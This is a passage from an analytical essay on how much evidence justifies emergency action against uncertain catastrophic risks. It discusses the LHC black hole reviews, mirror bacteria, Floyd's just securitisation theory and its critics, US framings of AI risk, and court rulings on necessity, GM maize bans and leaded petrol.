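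CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, published its first safety review of the collider in 2003. For black holes, the review relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that very small ones evaporate almost instantly. Most physicists accept the theory, but nobody has observed this evaporation. A second review in 2008 therefore covered what would happen if the theory were wrong. Cosmic rays have already produced about 100,000 times as many comparable collisions on Earth as the collider would in its whole planned life, without destroying the planet.

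This argument also had a gap. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one created in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If the collider could make black holes that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, cosmic rays would have destroyed many of these stars long ago.

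Ord and his colleagues thought that the reviews were commendably thorough, but not infallible. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 10,000 if it is, their formula gives:

(0.999 × 10<sup>−9</sup>) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup>) ≈ 1.01 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

That is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

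The figure of one in 10,000 is an estimate of how dangerous the collider would seem if we disregarded the safety argument, and people could reasonably put it much higher or lower. The chance of a flaw in the argument is easier to reduce. If a second argument is also wrong one time in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the first's, both will fail only one time in a million. The risk from flawed arguments then falls from one in ten million to one in ten billion. In practice, errors tend to be correlated, because the same physicists often check both arguments and share assumptions. If the second argument fails in one of every ten cases in which the first does, the risk from flaws is one in 100 million.

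This is why the 2008 review improved on the 2003 review even though both reached the same conclusion. Some theories predicted that the collider could make black holes, so by Hopster's tests a black hole disaster had a little plausibility while its dismissal depended on a single unobserved effect. After the 2008 review, there were independent lines of evidence against such a disaster, including a natural precedent. It is reasonable to think that the threat no longer met the de minimis requirement when the collider started up later that year.

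### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have had to consider a danger with no natural precedent. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things use almost only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

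In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains the main argument. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to recognise mirror-image ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. A sufficiently robust mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory could then spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment, with no obvious way to remove it.

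The group included people with good reasons to want the research to continue. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. They now think that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that the risks are acceptable. Like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. That burden is difficult to meet because the most direct test of whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous would be to make one.

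The worst predictions are open to doubt, partly because a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use and so would start at a disadvantage. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports that, according to British scientific advisers, the reversed molecules that might hide the bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody has observed such an organism, so the predictions depend entirely on inference from ordinary biology. No one can give a trustworthy probability, but the threat meets the de minimis requirement because its mechanism is understood and work in several fields supports it.

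A ban would also have a downside, because mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. But the scientists' proposal would allow research on individual molecules and rule out only organisms that can reproduce. The signatories of the 2024 warning thought such organisms were at least a decade away, although The Straits Times notes that progress in AI and synthetic biology is bringing them closer.

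The mirror bacteria case comes nearer to Gardiner's conditions than the halt case does, because the world gives up relatively little by not making the bacteria and the possible harm is unacceptable. It fails the condition of a guarantee, because restraint by careful scientists doesn't stop a careless one. If somebody else makes the organism, the world suffers the catastrophe and has also lost the research. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States start on laws and treaties now, because they take so long, and do only limited work on countermeasures. RAND's summary describes the aim as preventing creation "by anyone, anywhere".

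By late 2026 the restraint on making mirror organisms was still largely voluntary. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that it has held so far, and that it could hold because the field was small, its pioneers were willing to give up their own work, companies had not invested in mirror organisms, and no government had staked its competitive position on making one first. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* found that governments had not yet set out policies. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss what to do.

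The evidence about mirror cells is good enough to justify what scientists have asked for, mainly because they asked early. With years to spare, governments can pass laws through the usual process, fund research into the open questions about infection, and let work on useful molecules continue. If they wait until a laboratory is a few weeks from finishing a mirror cell, they may have to seize its equipment on much the same evidence.

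## Securitisation: how a danger is declared an emergency, and when that is justified

The warning about mirror bacteria was detailed, but it led mainly to voluntary restraint. Even with strong evidence, a danger becomes an emergency only when somebody with enough standing presents it as one and enough other people agree. Researchers in international relations call this process *securitisation*. Most of them study how it happens, while the political scientist Rita Floyd has tried to work out when it is justified.

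### From a warning to exceptional measures

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around the Danish scholar Ole Wæver. Its best-known statement is a 1998 book by Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, an issue becomes an emergency in three steps:

1. A speaker, usually a political leader, announces that something people value will not survive unless the authorities act at once. It may be a state, a species, a way of life or the whole of humanity.
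2. An audience accepts this claim.
3. The authorities take exceptional measures, breaking rules that they would normally have to follow.

Emergency measures vary with the issue. In *The ethics of securitisation*, a 2021 interview with Mitja Sardoc, Floyd mentions lockdowns and forced quarantine for epidemics, detention without trial for terrorism, and a temporary shutdown of the internet for cyber-attacks.

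The Copenhagen School borrowed from philosophers of language the idea that people can do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise. Similarly, a minister who declares that the nation's survival is at stake changes what the government can do next, whether or not the declaration is true.

The theory therefore explains how emergencies arise, but it sets no evidence threshold for them. A leader needs as much evidence as it takes to convince the audience, which might be a lot or none. Floyd complains in the interview that scholars who keep to the original theory can't oppose an emergency over immigration by arguing that immigrants are harmless, because they study only how people construct threats. Copenhagen scholars usually prefer ordinary politics, since emergencies give power to a small elite and cut debate short. But that is a reason to be wary of every emergency, so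 it doesn't help distinguish the well-founded ones.

### Iraq, and dangers that never became emergencies

The 2003 invasion of Iraq went through all three steps based on a threat that wasn't real. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of research in the field, President George W. Bush convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction that he could easily use. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, failed to convince the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to send the army. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles.

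The review distinguishes an audience's moral support from its formal mandate, and Blair needed only the mandate. Neither shows that the evidence is sound. Members of Parliament relied largely on the government's own account of secret intelligence, so their vote was not an independent check of the evidence.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied the opposite failure, asking why states so seldom take emergency action against dangers to humanity as a whole. Researchers call such action *macrosecuritisation*. His 2023 doctoral thesis covers the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. Sears concluded that success depends on agreement among the great powers, because no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf. When leaders think mainly about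 protecting their own nation, they fear their rivals more than the common danger.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries then built thousands of warheads. The bomb had already destroyed two cities, so neither government doubted what it could do. More evidence of the danger would therefore probably not have changed the outcome.

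National self-interest can also benefit humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons to make such weapons less likely to spread to its adversaries. This lowered the risk of a biological attack for everyone, and an international ban followed.

Together with Iraq, Sears's cases suggest that an audience's acceptance is a poor guide to how serious a danger is. They don't prove that it was always a mistake not to declare an emergency. There has been no nuclear war since 1946, so judging that year's failure requires estimating how likely such a war was and whether international control would have prevented it.

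### Floyd's five conditions

In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd set out to provide a standard for when emergency measures are justified that doesn't depend on who wins the argument. She modelled it on just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible, and called it just securitisation theory. Emergency measures and wars both involve acts that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable. Floyd wants to make emergency measures rarer, and she accepts that no real emergency may ever have met her conditions.

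Floyd, in *Symposium introduction* (2022), which opens an exchange with four critics, lists five conditions for starting a securitisation:

1. *Just reason*: there is an "objective existential threat", meaning a danger that "with a sufficiently high probability" threatens the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species.
2. *Just referent*: whatever is in danger deserves protection because it helps to meet basic human needs. Human beings qualify automatically.
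3. *Right intention*: those who declare the emergency sincerely mean to protect what they say they are protecting.
4. *Proportionality*: the expected good is greater than the expected harm, counting only the good of averting this threat.
5. *Chance of success*: emergency measures are more likely to avert the threat than less harmful alternatives.

A just reason and a just referent together form a "just cause". Emergency action that meets all five conditions is permissible, but not yet obligatory.

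The halt case meets most of the conditions easily. The people in danger deserve protection, and we can assume the government is sincere. The halt is proportionate because on average it would prevent more harm than it would cause. It is also probably more likely to work than asking the owners to be careful.

It is harder to decide whether there is a just reason, because Floyd doesn't put a figure on "a sufficiently high probability". If the required probability falls as the stakes rise, a 0.5% chance of 10 million deaths may well be enough. If the danger has to be *probable*, the halt is impermissible however large the catastrophe, because Floyd holds that nobody can satisfy the other conditions without a just cause. The stricter reading fits her wish to make emergencies rarer, but it would rule out emergency action against most catastrophic technological risks, since experts seldom think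 that a new process will probably kill millions. The looser reading is better for these risks, though it makes proportionality the main limit on emergency action.

A halt can meet the success condition even when a half measure has a lower expected loss. Capping the facility's size has an expected loss of 15,000 lives, against 20,000 for a halt, but the cap would still let a million people die in cases where a halt would save everyone. The halt meets the condition because it is more likely to avert the catastrophe. Under Floyd's separate rule for conduct during an emergency, officials should use effective measures that do the least overall harm. That rule favours the cap, but only if a measure that might leave a million people dead counts as effective.

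The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected in the symposium that the slave uprisings of the 18th and 19th centuries would be unjustified under the success condition, because they had no realistic hope of winning. Floyd replied that emergency measures need only a better chance of success than the alternatives, however small. A halt that foreign rivals would almost certainly undermine could pass this test, but it would still have to be proportionate. With a 0.5% chance of danger, the halt prevents more deaths than it causes only if it would prevent more than 20% of catastrophes.

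Just war theorists usually require a legitimate authority to declare war. Floyd drops this requirement, partly so that people can defend themselves against states that threaten them or fail to protect them. Dropping it is risky when a technological danger is uncertain. If a hundred campaign groups each assessed a laboratory, the group that most overestimated the danger would be the first to conclude that it was justified in sabotaging the equipment. The sabotage might well violate Floyd's other conditions, but the equipment would already be damaged.

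### When the threat turns out not to be real

Floyd's success condition depends on what the available evidence suggests. Her threat condition seems to depend on the facts instead, since she writes in the 2022 list that only real threats can justify this kind of rule-breaking. Taken literally, this would permit one government to break the rules and forbid another with identical evidence from doing so, depending on facts that neither could know.

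In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd (2024) removes most of this tension by explaining that she means "objective" in the evidence-relative sense. People can know all the facts only in hindsight, if at all, so they could never act in time if they had to wait for them. She compares emergencies with infrastructure, which governments plan years ahead using population projections.

Under Floyd's 2024 definition, a securitisation based on good evidence can be permissible even if the threat turns out not to be real. She may have held a slightly different view in her 2019 book. *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* (Rataj, 2022), a critical master's thesis, reports that she then thought such a securitisation could be *excused*, which would normally imply that it was wrong. The 2024 definition is the better guide to her view because it is later and more explicit.

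Floyd adds that the evidence must approximate the facts, and that people who fail to gather such evidence are culpable. She probably means that governments are to blame for careless inquiries, which is close to the view that the relevant evidence is whatever a competent inquiry could have found in time. If she meant that misleading evidence always makes a government culpable, she would be bringing back the fact-relative standard.

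By that standard, the handling of the inquiry counts more heavily against the invasion of Iraq than the absence of weapons, which doesn't settle whether the invasion was wrong. United Nations inspectors were searching Iraq until days before the invasion, and their head, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council that the work would take months, not years.

False alarms can also occur within a justified emergency. In 2005, during a real terrorist campaign in London, armed police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician on his way to work, because they wrongly suspected him of terrorism. Good evidence of a general threat isn't good evidence against each person the emergency measures affect. Similarly, a government that has shown one type of process to be dangerous may still have little evidence against a particular facility that uses a modified version of it.

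### Why a duty requires more

Floyd sets a higher threshold for an obligation to take emergency action, which she bases on the idea of last resort. Floyd (2019), in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, compares three readings of that idea:

| Reading of "last resort" | When a state must take emergency action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | It has exhausted every alternative | There is nearly always something else to try, so the duty would almost never arise |
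| **Moderate** | It has tried the plausible alternatives at least once, and they have failed | People may die during the delay |
| **Weak** | Emergency action looks like the best option | Very small differences between the options could create a duty |

Floyd chooses the moderate reading. She rejects the weak one partly because it would oblige a state to declare an emergency when doing so had a 51% chance of success and ordinary politics had a 49% chance. The example also raises a doubt about her rule for when a state *may* declare an emergency, since a two-point advantage would meet her success condition there too.

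Some philosophers deny that action in such cases can be permitted without also being a duty. Kieran Oberman argues that no war to rescue foreigners is optional. If the war would place a greater burden on a country's people than they have a duty to bear, the government may not impose it on them. If it wouldn't, and the war is otherwise just, the government must fight.

Floyd defends the gap partly by appealing to autonomy. She thinks letting actors choose how to respond to a threat has moral value, as long as every option has a reasonable prospect of working. This argument is weak when a government is deciding whether to protect its own citizens, because its freedom to choose is worth little to the people who might die.

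Her argument from certainty is better. Until somebody tries the alternatives, the claim that emergency measures would work best is only a forecast. A government has much stronger grounds for harsh measures if it has tried milder ones and they failed. The milder measures may also solve part of the problem. If a government faces ten threats and can manage only five emergencies, trying ordinary measures first may reduce the number of threats that need emergency action.

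One of Floyd's examples is a severe outbreak of dengue fever, which mosquitoes spread, in an imaginary country. The government could hand out nets and insect repellent and teach people to cover their water containers. Emergency measures might include curfews, compulsory detention of infected people and large-scale spraying by the army. If new infections don't fall within days or weeks, the ordinary measures have failed and the government must take emergency measures, provided that these meet her other conditions and don't cost too much.

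How long to wait depends on how quickly a failure would show. For climate policy, Floyd thinks it could take 18 months or more, because a mild winter or a recession can reduce emissions temporarily. She considers a shorter wait for deadlier threats but decides that no such formula works. The government should allow enough time for the alternatives to fail, but not so much that it endangers people needlessly. It should also try the alternatives together rather than one after another. If people disagree about whether enough time has passed, it should publish the evidence and ask what a reasonable person would conclude.

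The dengue example works well because doctors can count the patients. Everybody knows the disease is there, and the trial shows which remedy controls it. Such a trial helps much less when people doubt whether the danger exists at all. If the government in the halt case asks the facility's owners to wait and they refuse, it learns that asking doesn't work, but not whether the process would have killed anyone.

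### Catastrophes that allow only one attempt

If a government has a duty to halt a process only after the alternatives have failed, that duty may arise too late, because the failure may itself be the catastrophe. Some alternatives can fail harmlessly. For example, the owners can refuse a voluntary delay within an afternoon, and the government can then move on to another option. But if it relies on stricter monitoring, it may learn that monitoring isn't enough only when 10 million people are dying.

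Floyd recognises that delay can cost innocent lives. Her partial answer is that governments are *permitted* to act before they have tried the alternatives. This protects a government from criticism if it wants to act, but does nothing for the people who die if it chooses to wait.

Floyd also makes an exception when the evidence is sufficient without a trial. If ballistic missiles are on their way, a government that can intercept them must do so, because it is too late for diplomacy. She adds that modelling can sometimes take the place of a trial. In her 2019 article on last resort, she had already argued that states must use all available means against a catastrophe such as a highly contagious plague that could threaten everyone.

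Under the exception, a government can have a duty to stop a process before it has run. Suppose engineers can show that monitoring would detect a runaway reaction only a second before it became unstoppable. The government then has good evidence that monitoring is useless, so Floyd's reason for trying it no longer applies.

The missile example is less helpful for deciding how likely the threat has to be. A government that sees missiles on its radar is nearly certain they are coming, and firing interceptors at a false signal does little harm. In the halt case, the danger has only a 0.5% chance of being real, and acting on a false alarm leads to 10,000 deaths. Floyd's exception covers evidence that the alternatives won't work, but not how much doubt about the danger itself is compatible with a duty.

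The evidence needed should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A doubtful radar signal can justify launching interceptors but be far too weak to justify firing nuclear missiles in return. If a process allows only one attempt, a government could have a duty to pause it for a month on evidence that would permit, but not require, a year's halt. Varying the standard in this way goes beyond what Floyd proposes, but it fits her exception better than requiring the same certainty for every measure.

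### Time, risk and other people's intentions

In the symposium, Ian Loader, a criminologist at Oxford, doubts that anyone will have time to apply Floyd's conditions in an emergency. The conditions require officials to gather evidence and compare the likely results of inaction, ordinary politics and emergency measures, but the purpose of declaring an emergency is to act fast. He also expects leaders to deny that they are securitising anything, because people in a moral panic seldom recognise it.

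Floyd replies that leaders who securitise an issue are usually more aware of what they are doing than people caught up in a panic. She also points out that two weeks passed in Britain between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home for seven days and the lockdown becoming law. This shows that there was time to think, but waiting also did harm because the virus was spreading rapidly. She adds that moral rules can influence leaders once they are well established. Governments that go to war usually try hard to justify themselves, which gives the public something to hold them to. But the invasion of Iraq went ahead even though, as Floyd notes, the public debate about it drew on just war ideas.

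Loader's objection is strongest for dangers that nobody foresaw. For foreseen dangers, officials can do the slow work in advance. A regulator could decide before any emergency which test result would justify closing a plant, and would then only have to check whether a result met that standard.

Paul Roe, a security scholar, argues that Floyd's idea of security is too narrow because it covers only the elimination of threats. He gives the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can *eliminate* the threat by arresting the burglars, householders can *manage* it with fences and alarms, or the town can *transform* the situation by helping the young people find work. On his reading, Floyd's theory would suit a ban on the process in the halt case better than a cap on its size, which manages the danger but leaves some of it.

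Floyd largely accepts the criticism. She focused on the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify, and she agrees that managing risks needs moral principles too. But more harmful measures need stronger justification, so she doubts a single theory can cover measures of every kind.

Managing a risk isn't always milder than countering a threat. Roe notes that the United States and Britain gave two reasons for invading Iraq: the threat that Saddam Hussein's future weapons would pose to his neighbours and others, and the risk that such weapons would reach terrorists whom nobody could yet identify. Inspectors could look for weapons, but no search could rule out that an unknown group might one day obtain some. A government that is allowed to go to war over vague risks therefore needs even less evidence than one that has to point to a definite threat.

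Roe also argues that a parliament can approve equally harmful measures after a long and normal debate. Floyd answers that this would still be ordinary politics, because nobody has declared an existential threat. A firm that the government closes down may suffer the same harm either way, but the slower route gives it more time to challenge the evidence.

Rataj raises the more basic problem that a government may be unable to tell whether a threat from another state is real. Floyd would compare what the state says with what it does, then look at its capabilities, such as its weapons, military budget and available soldiers. Rataj replies that fear and aggression can produce the same behaviour. Two states that want only to be safe may each buy weapons, alarm the other and drift towards war, a pattern known as the security dilemma. Governments also keep their capabilities secret, and outsiders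 can hardly measure an army's morale.

Rataj is right that intentions are uncertain, but Floyd doesn't require certainty, and a government can estimate the probability that a rival means to attack. The security dilemma is still a serious problem for her theory. If each side has good but misleading evidence about the other, they may both be permitted to take emergency action, and each side's measures will look to the other like proof of hostility.

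A laboratory accident doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has to intend it. Floyd's theory also covers threats that people cause through ignorance or neglect, as well as natural disasters. The problem does arise if states are racing to develop a dangerous technology, since each has to guess whether the others would stop if it did. Rataj also asks how much certainty is enough and who should judge it, and those questions apply to every kind of threat. Floyd answers the second by appealing to a reasonable person, but that test is hard to apply when the evidence is secret.

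### Ending an emergency

Governments may start an emergency without being obliged to, but Floyd thinks they always have a duty to end one that isn't justified. They must end an emergency immediately if it was unjust from the beginning, and otherwise once they have neutralised the original threat and any related new ones. Ideally they should announce the end publicly and withdraw the measures at once. They should then repair some of the damage so that the conflict doesn't start again.

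This rule is harder to apply to a threat that may never have existed than to an epidemic, because nobody can neutralise a danger that isn't there. On the evidence-relative standard, the emergency should end when the evidence no longer supports it. In the halt case, a negative result on the test that detects 90% of real dangers would bring the chance of catastrophe below the break-even probability. The government should then lift the halt, even though the test has not changed how dangerous the process is.

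Officials may not want to end emergency measures. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who also contributed to the symposium, gives the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Within 17 days, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution requiring every member state to change its criminal law to combat terrorist financing. Some of the committees and offices created afterwards have mandates with an end date, but the UN always renews them. The changes to national law were permanent from the start, and de Londras sees no way to undo any of these measures.

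Floyd thinks ending these measures would be politically difficult but not impossible. One way would be to give the institutions another real threat to work on, though this might only move the emergency elsewhere, and she questions whether it would be morally justifiable.

An expiry date is therefore weak protection if renewal is routine. A better safeguard would be to make officials justify each renewal with current evidence that meets the same threshold as the original order. This would also discourage them from using Floyd's exception for "related" new threats to prolong an old emergency.

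### Two ways of presenting AI as a danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used securitisation theory to study how influential Americans and US institutions talk about AI. They collected 25 "speech acts", such as reports, public statements and articles, from government bodies, technical experts and the news media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, including "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

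They found two main framings in the government texts. In the *threat* framing, a hostile actor or a direct danger puts something valued at risk, and the authorities must act urgently. In the *risk* framing, the danger is more diffuse, and the authorities have to keep managing it so that it doesn't lead to harm. Two official documents show the contrast:

| | Interim report of the National Security Commission on AI (2019) | President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) |
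|---|---|---|
| **Main framing** | Threat | Risk |
| **Share of codes about militarisation** | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| **Share of codes about regulation** | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission referred to China 696 times. Technical experts more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity, as in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One exception was an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which concentrated on the rivalry between the United States and China.

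These counts show how people present a danger, but not whether it is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that securitising an issue doesn't imply that it truly endangers a state. A false warning would receive the same codes as a true one if it used the same words. The study also doesn't measure how many people accepted the warnings, and 25 texts are too few to show how common each framing is. Most of the threat-framed documents date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-framed ones from Joe Biden's, but the researchers consider this comparison inconclusive.

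The threat framing favours secrecy, military investment and other exceptional measures. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that competition between states to build it could make them less careful, and might even tempt one of them to attack a rival's data centres. The risk framing instead favours precaution, safety margins, monitoring and regulation.

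They prefer the risk framing because it lets a country take the danger seriously without staying in a permanent state of emergency, and because it makes international agreement easier. They concede that it can make people feel constantly insecure. They base their preference on a policy argument, not on the word counts, and they assume that regulation can work in time. If strong evidence showed that a catastrophe was close, ordinary rules might be too slow, whichever framing people preferred.

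The threat framing can also lead to measures that protect everyone. A state that feared AI-designed biological weapons might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or it might tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders. It might also require AI companies to guard their models against theft by a rival, which would keep the models from terrorists too.

Many of the proposed rules for AI can be introduced without declaring an emergency. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, much as regulators expect of drug and aircraft manufacturers. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that before a government could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability, leaders would probably have to convince the public that AI was a threat to national or global security.

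## What the law requires before emergency measures

A government may have to defend an emergency measure in court even after persuading the public to accept it. Judges have had to decide how much evidence such measures need in disputes over dams, genetically modified maize, leaded petrol and weedkillers. None of those dangers was on the scale of 10 million deaths, but the judges had to give reasons for the threshold they chose.

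### The plea of necessity

Under the plea of necessity, international law sometimes excuses a state that breaks an obligation in an emergency. The standard version is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The state must show that its action was "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state helped to cause the emergency.

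The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. When other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no country protested. The peril was clear because oil was already in the sea.

The commentary to Article 25 is less clear about dangers that experts dispute. It requires the peril to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible". But it also allows some uncertainty about the future, as long as the peril is "clearly established on the basis of the evidence reasonably available at the time".

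### The Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube, with the main power plant at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and a second dam at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989, when the Gabčíkovo dam was 85% complete, and abandoned the Nagymaros dam in October. It later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity" before the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1997.

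Hungary's evidence consisted mainly of predictions that groundwater would fall, river wildlife would die out, and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield less water of worse quality. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk unacceptable but admitted that nobody could be certain the damage would occur. The committee thought a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split, cited other studies and argued that engineers could largely remedy any problems.

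The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but it rejected Hungary's plea. It held that Hungary's uncertainties might be serious, but "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice". Most of the feared damage would also have come slowly, and a distant peril can count as imminent only if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary had alternatives too, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or treating river water for Budapest, and their higher cost made no difference. Hungary had also helped to create the situation by agreeing to speed up the project in February 1989, only three months before it suspended the work.

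The court's reasoning fits an evidence-relative standard better than a fact-relative one, although its demand for proof that a "real" peril existed in 1989 suggests the latter. Both sides had submitted a mass of scientific material, and the court said it didn't need to decide whose science was better. It would have had to decide that if the facts alone had mattered. Instead, it looked at what Hungary could establish in 1989, so later proof that the dams were dangerous would not have made the plea succeed.

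The answer is less certain in the opposite case, where strong evidence turns out to be misleading, because the court didn't have to decide it. The commentary refers to the evidence available at the time, which suggests that the plea would succeed. That seems right, because a state facing an apparent peril has no better way to judge it than a state facing a real one.

The standard is probably evidence-relative, but the threshold is very high. Suppose a treaty obliged the government in the halt case to let the process start. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe would almost certainly not support a plea of necessity, even if the process were due to start the next day and the expected loss were 50,000 lives. The court wrote that imminence goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'", and it rejected the perils at Gabčíkovo because they were not "sufficiently certain". It did not say that a greater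 harm could make up for a lower probability.

The test for necessity should be strict because a state that pleads it has usually acted on its own judgement against another state that did nothing wrong. Germany claimed necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the International Law Commission describes as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. Under a looser test, any government could escape an inconvenient treaty by citing one scientist's concerns.

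Still, the threshold works badly for new technologies. The Hungarian scientists wanted data that nobody could collect until the works were complete. Waiting for such data may be tolerable for a dam, whose operators can change the flow of water if the early results are bad, but not for a process that might kill millions the first time it runs. States can reduce this problem by writing emergency exceptions into their treaties, with a lower threshold and an independent body to apply it. A state also needs to plead necessity only when a measure would break an international obligation, which halting work at a domestic laboratory often would not.

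### Bans on approved maize

European Union law has separate thresholds for precaution and for emergency measures. Article 7 of its general food law allows temporary restrictions when an assessment finds a *possibility* of harm to health and the science is still uncertain. The restrictions must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. Article 34 of the regulation on genetically modified food and feed allows emergency measures against an already authorised product only when it is "evident" that the product is "likely to constitute a serious risk" to human health, animal health or the environment.

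The leading cases concern MON 810, a maize that the American company Monsanto modified to resist insects. France banned its cultivation in February 2008, and Monsanto and other seed producers challenged the ban in a French court, as Lexgo's *The ECJ rules that French ban on the cultivation of genetically modified crops is procedurally incorrect* (2011) recounts. The French court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court of Justice answered that a government must establish urgency as well as a clear and serious risk. In November 2011 France's highest administrative court annulled the ban because the agriculture ministry had not shown that the risk was high enough.

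Italy tried next, asking the European Commission in April 2013 for an emergency ban on growing the maize and sending studies from two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency, but it asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine the studies by the end of September. Italy imposed its own ban in July without waiting for the result. In September the authority reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence that would justify emergency measures. When Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and two others for growing the maize anyway, they argued that the ban was illegal.

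In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the precautionary principle alone could not justify an emergency ban on an authorised crop. Repeating a 2011 ruling, it said the government needed new evidence, from reliable scientific data, of a significant risk that clearly endangered health or the environment. The government could not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, based on "mere assumptions which have not yet been scientifically verified". Its risk assessment had to be as complete as possible in the circumstances, but the scientific account did not have to be finished.

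A hypothetical risk in this sense is different from an improbable one. A house fire is unlikely, but the risk is not hypothetical. If a minister guessed that a crop had a 50% chance of causing allergies, that risk would be hypothetical despite the high number. Inference from established science is harder to classify. For example, nobody has observed a mirror-image bacterium, but biologists have studied the immune mechanisms it might evade. Since the court allows for the circumstances, a careful assessment based on those mechanisms should count as more than mere assumption. Mirror bacteria are also not an authorised product, so the stricter rule would not apply to them.

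The court demanded more for emergency measures because authorised products have already passed a safety assessment, whereas Article 7 also covers food that nobody has assessed. The halt case shows why this makes sense in terms of probability. A negative result on the better test lowers the chance of danger to less than half the break-even probability. Before the test, the government would have needed no further evidence to justify a halt, but afterwards it would need new evidence at least 2.2 times as likely to appear if the process were dangerous as if it were harmless.

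But this argument supports only a modest increase in the threshold, and the EU's rule sets it much higher. The rest of the explanation is political. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) attributes the result to pre-emption, meaning that once the EU has authorised a crop, its rules leave member states little room to judge the risk themselves. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs* likewise interprets the ruling as reflecting the EU's wish to keep full control. Governments might otherwise use weak safety claims to keep out crops that they or their voters dislike.

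An earlier approval also provides little evidence about dangers that the assessors never considered. The Commission authorised MON 810 in 1998 after its scientific committee found no reason to expect harm. That finding is evidence against the hazards the committee examined, but hardly against one that scientists discovered 15 years later. The case for using the general precautionary threshold is much stronger for a newly discovered hazard.

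The procedural rules helped Italy more than the evidence threshold did. A member state that has told the Commission about an emergency may act if the Commission does not, and may keep its measure until the EU decides. The Commission never submitted the draft decision that would have settled Italy's case. National courts can review such a ban in the meantime, but the Court of Justice did not rule until four years after Italy imposed its ban.

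### Leaded petrol and the sliding scale

US courts have been more willing to let the severity of a harm make up for its low probability. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and other companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm.

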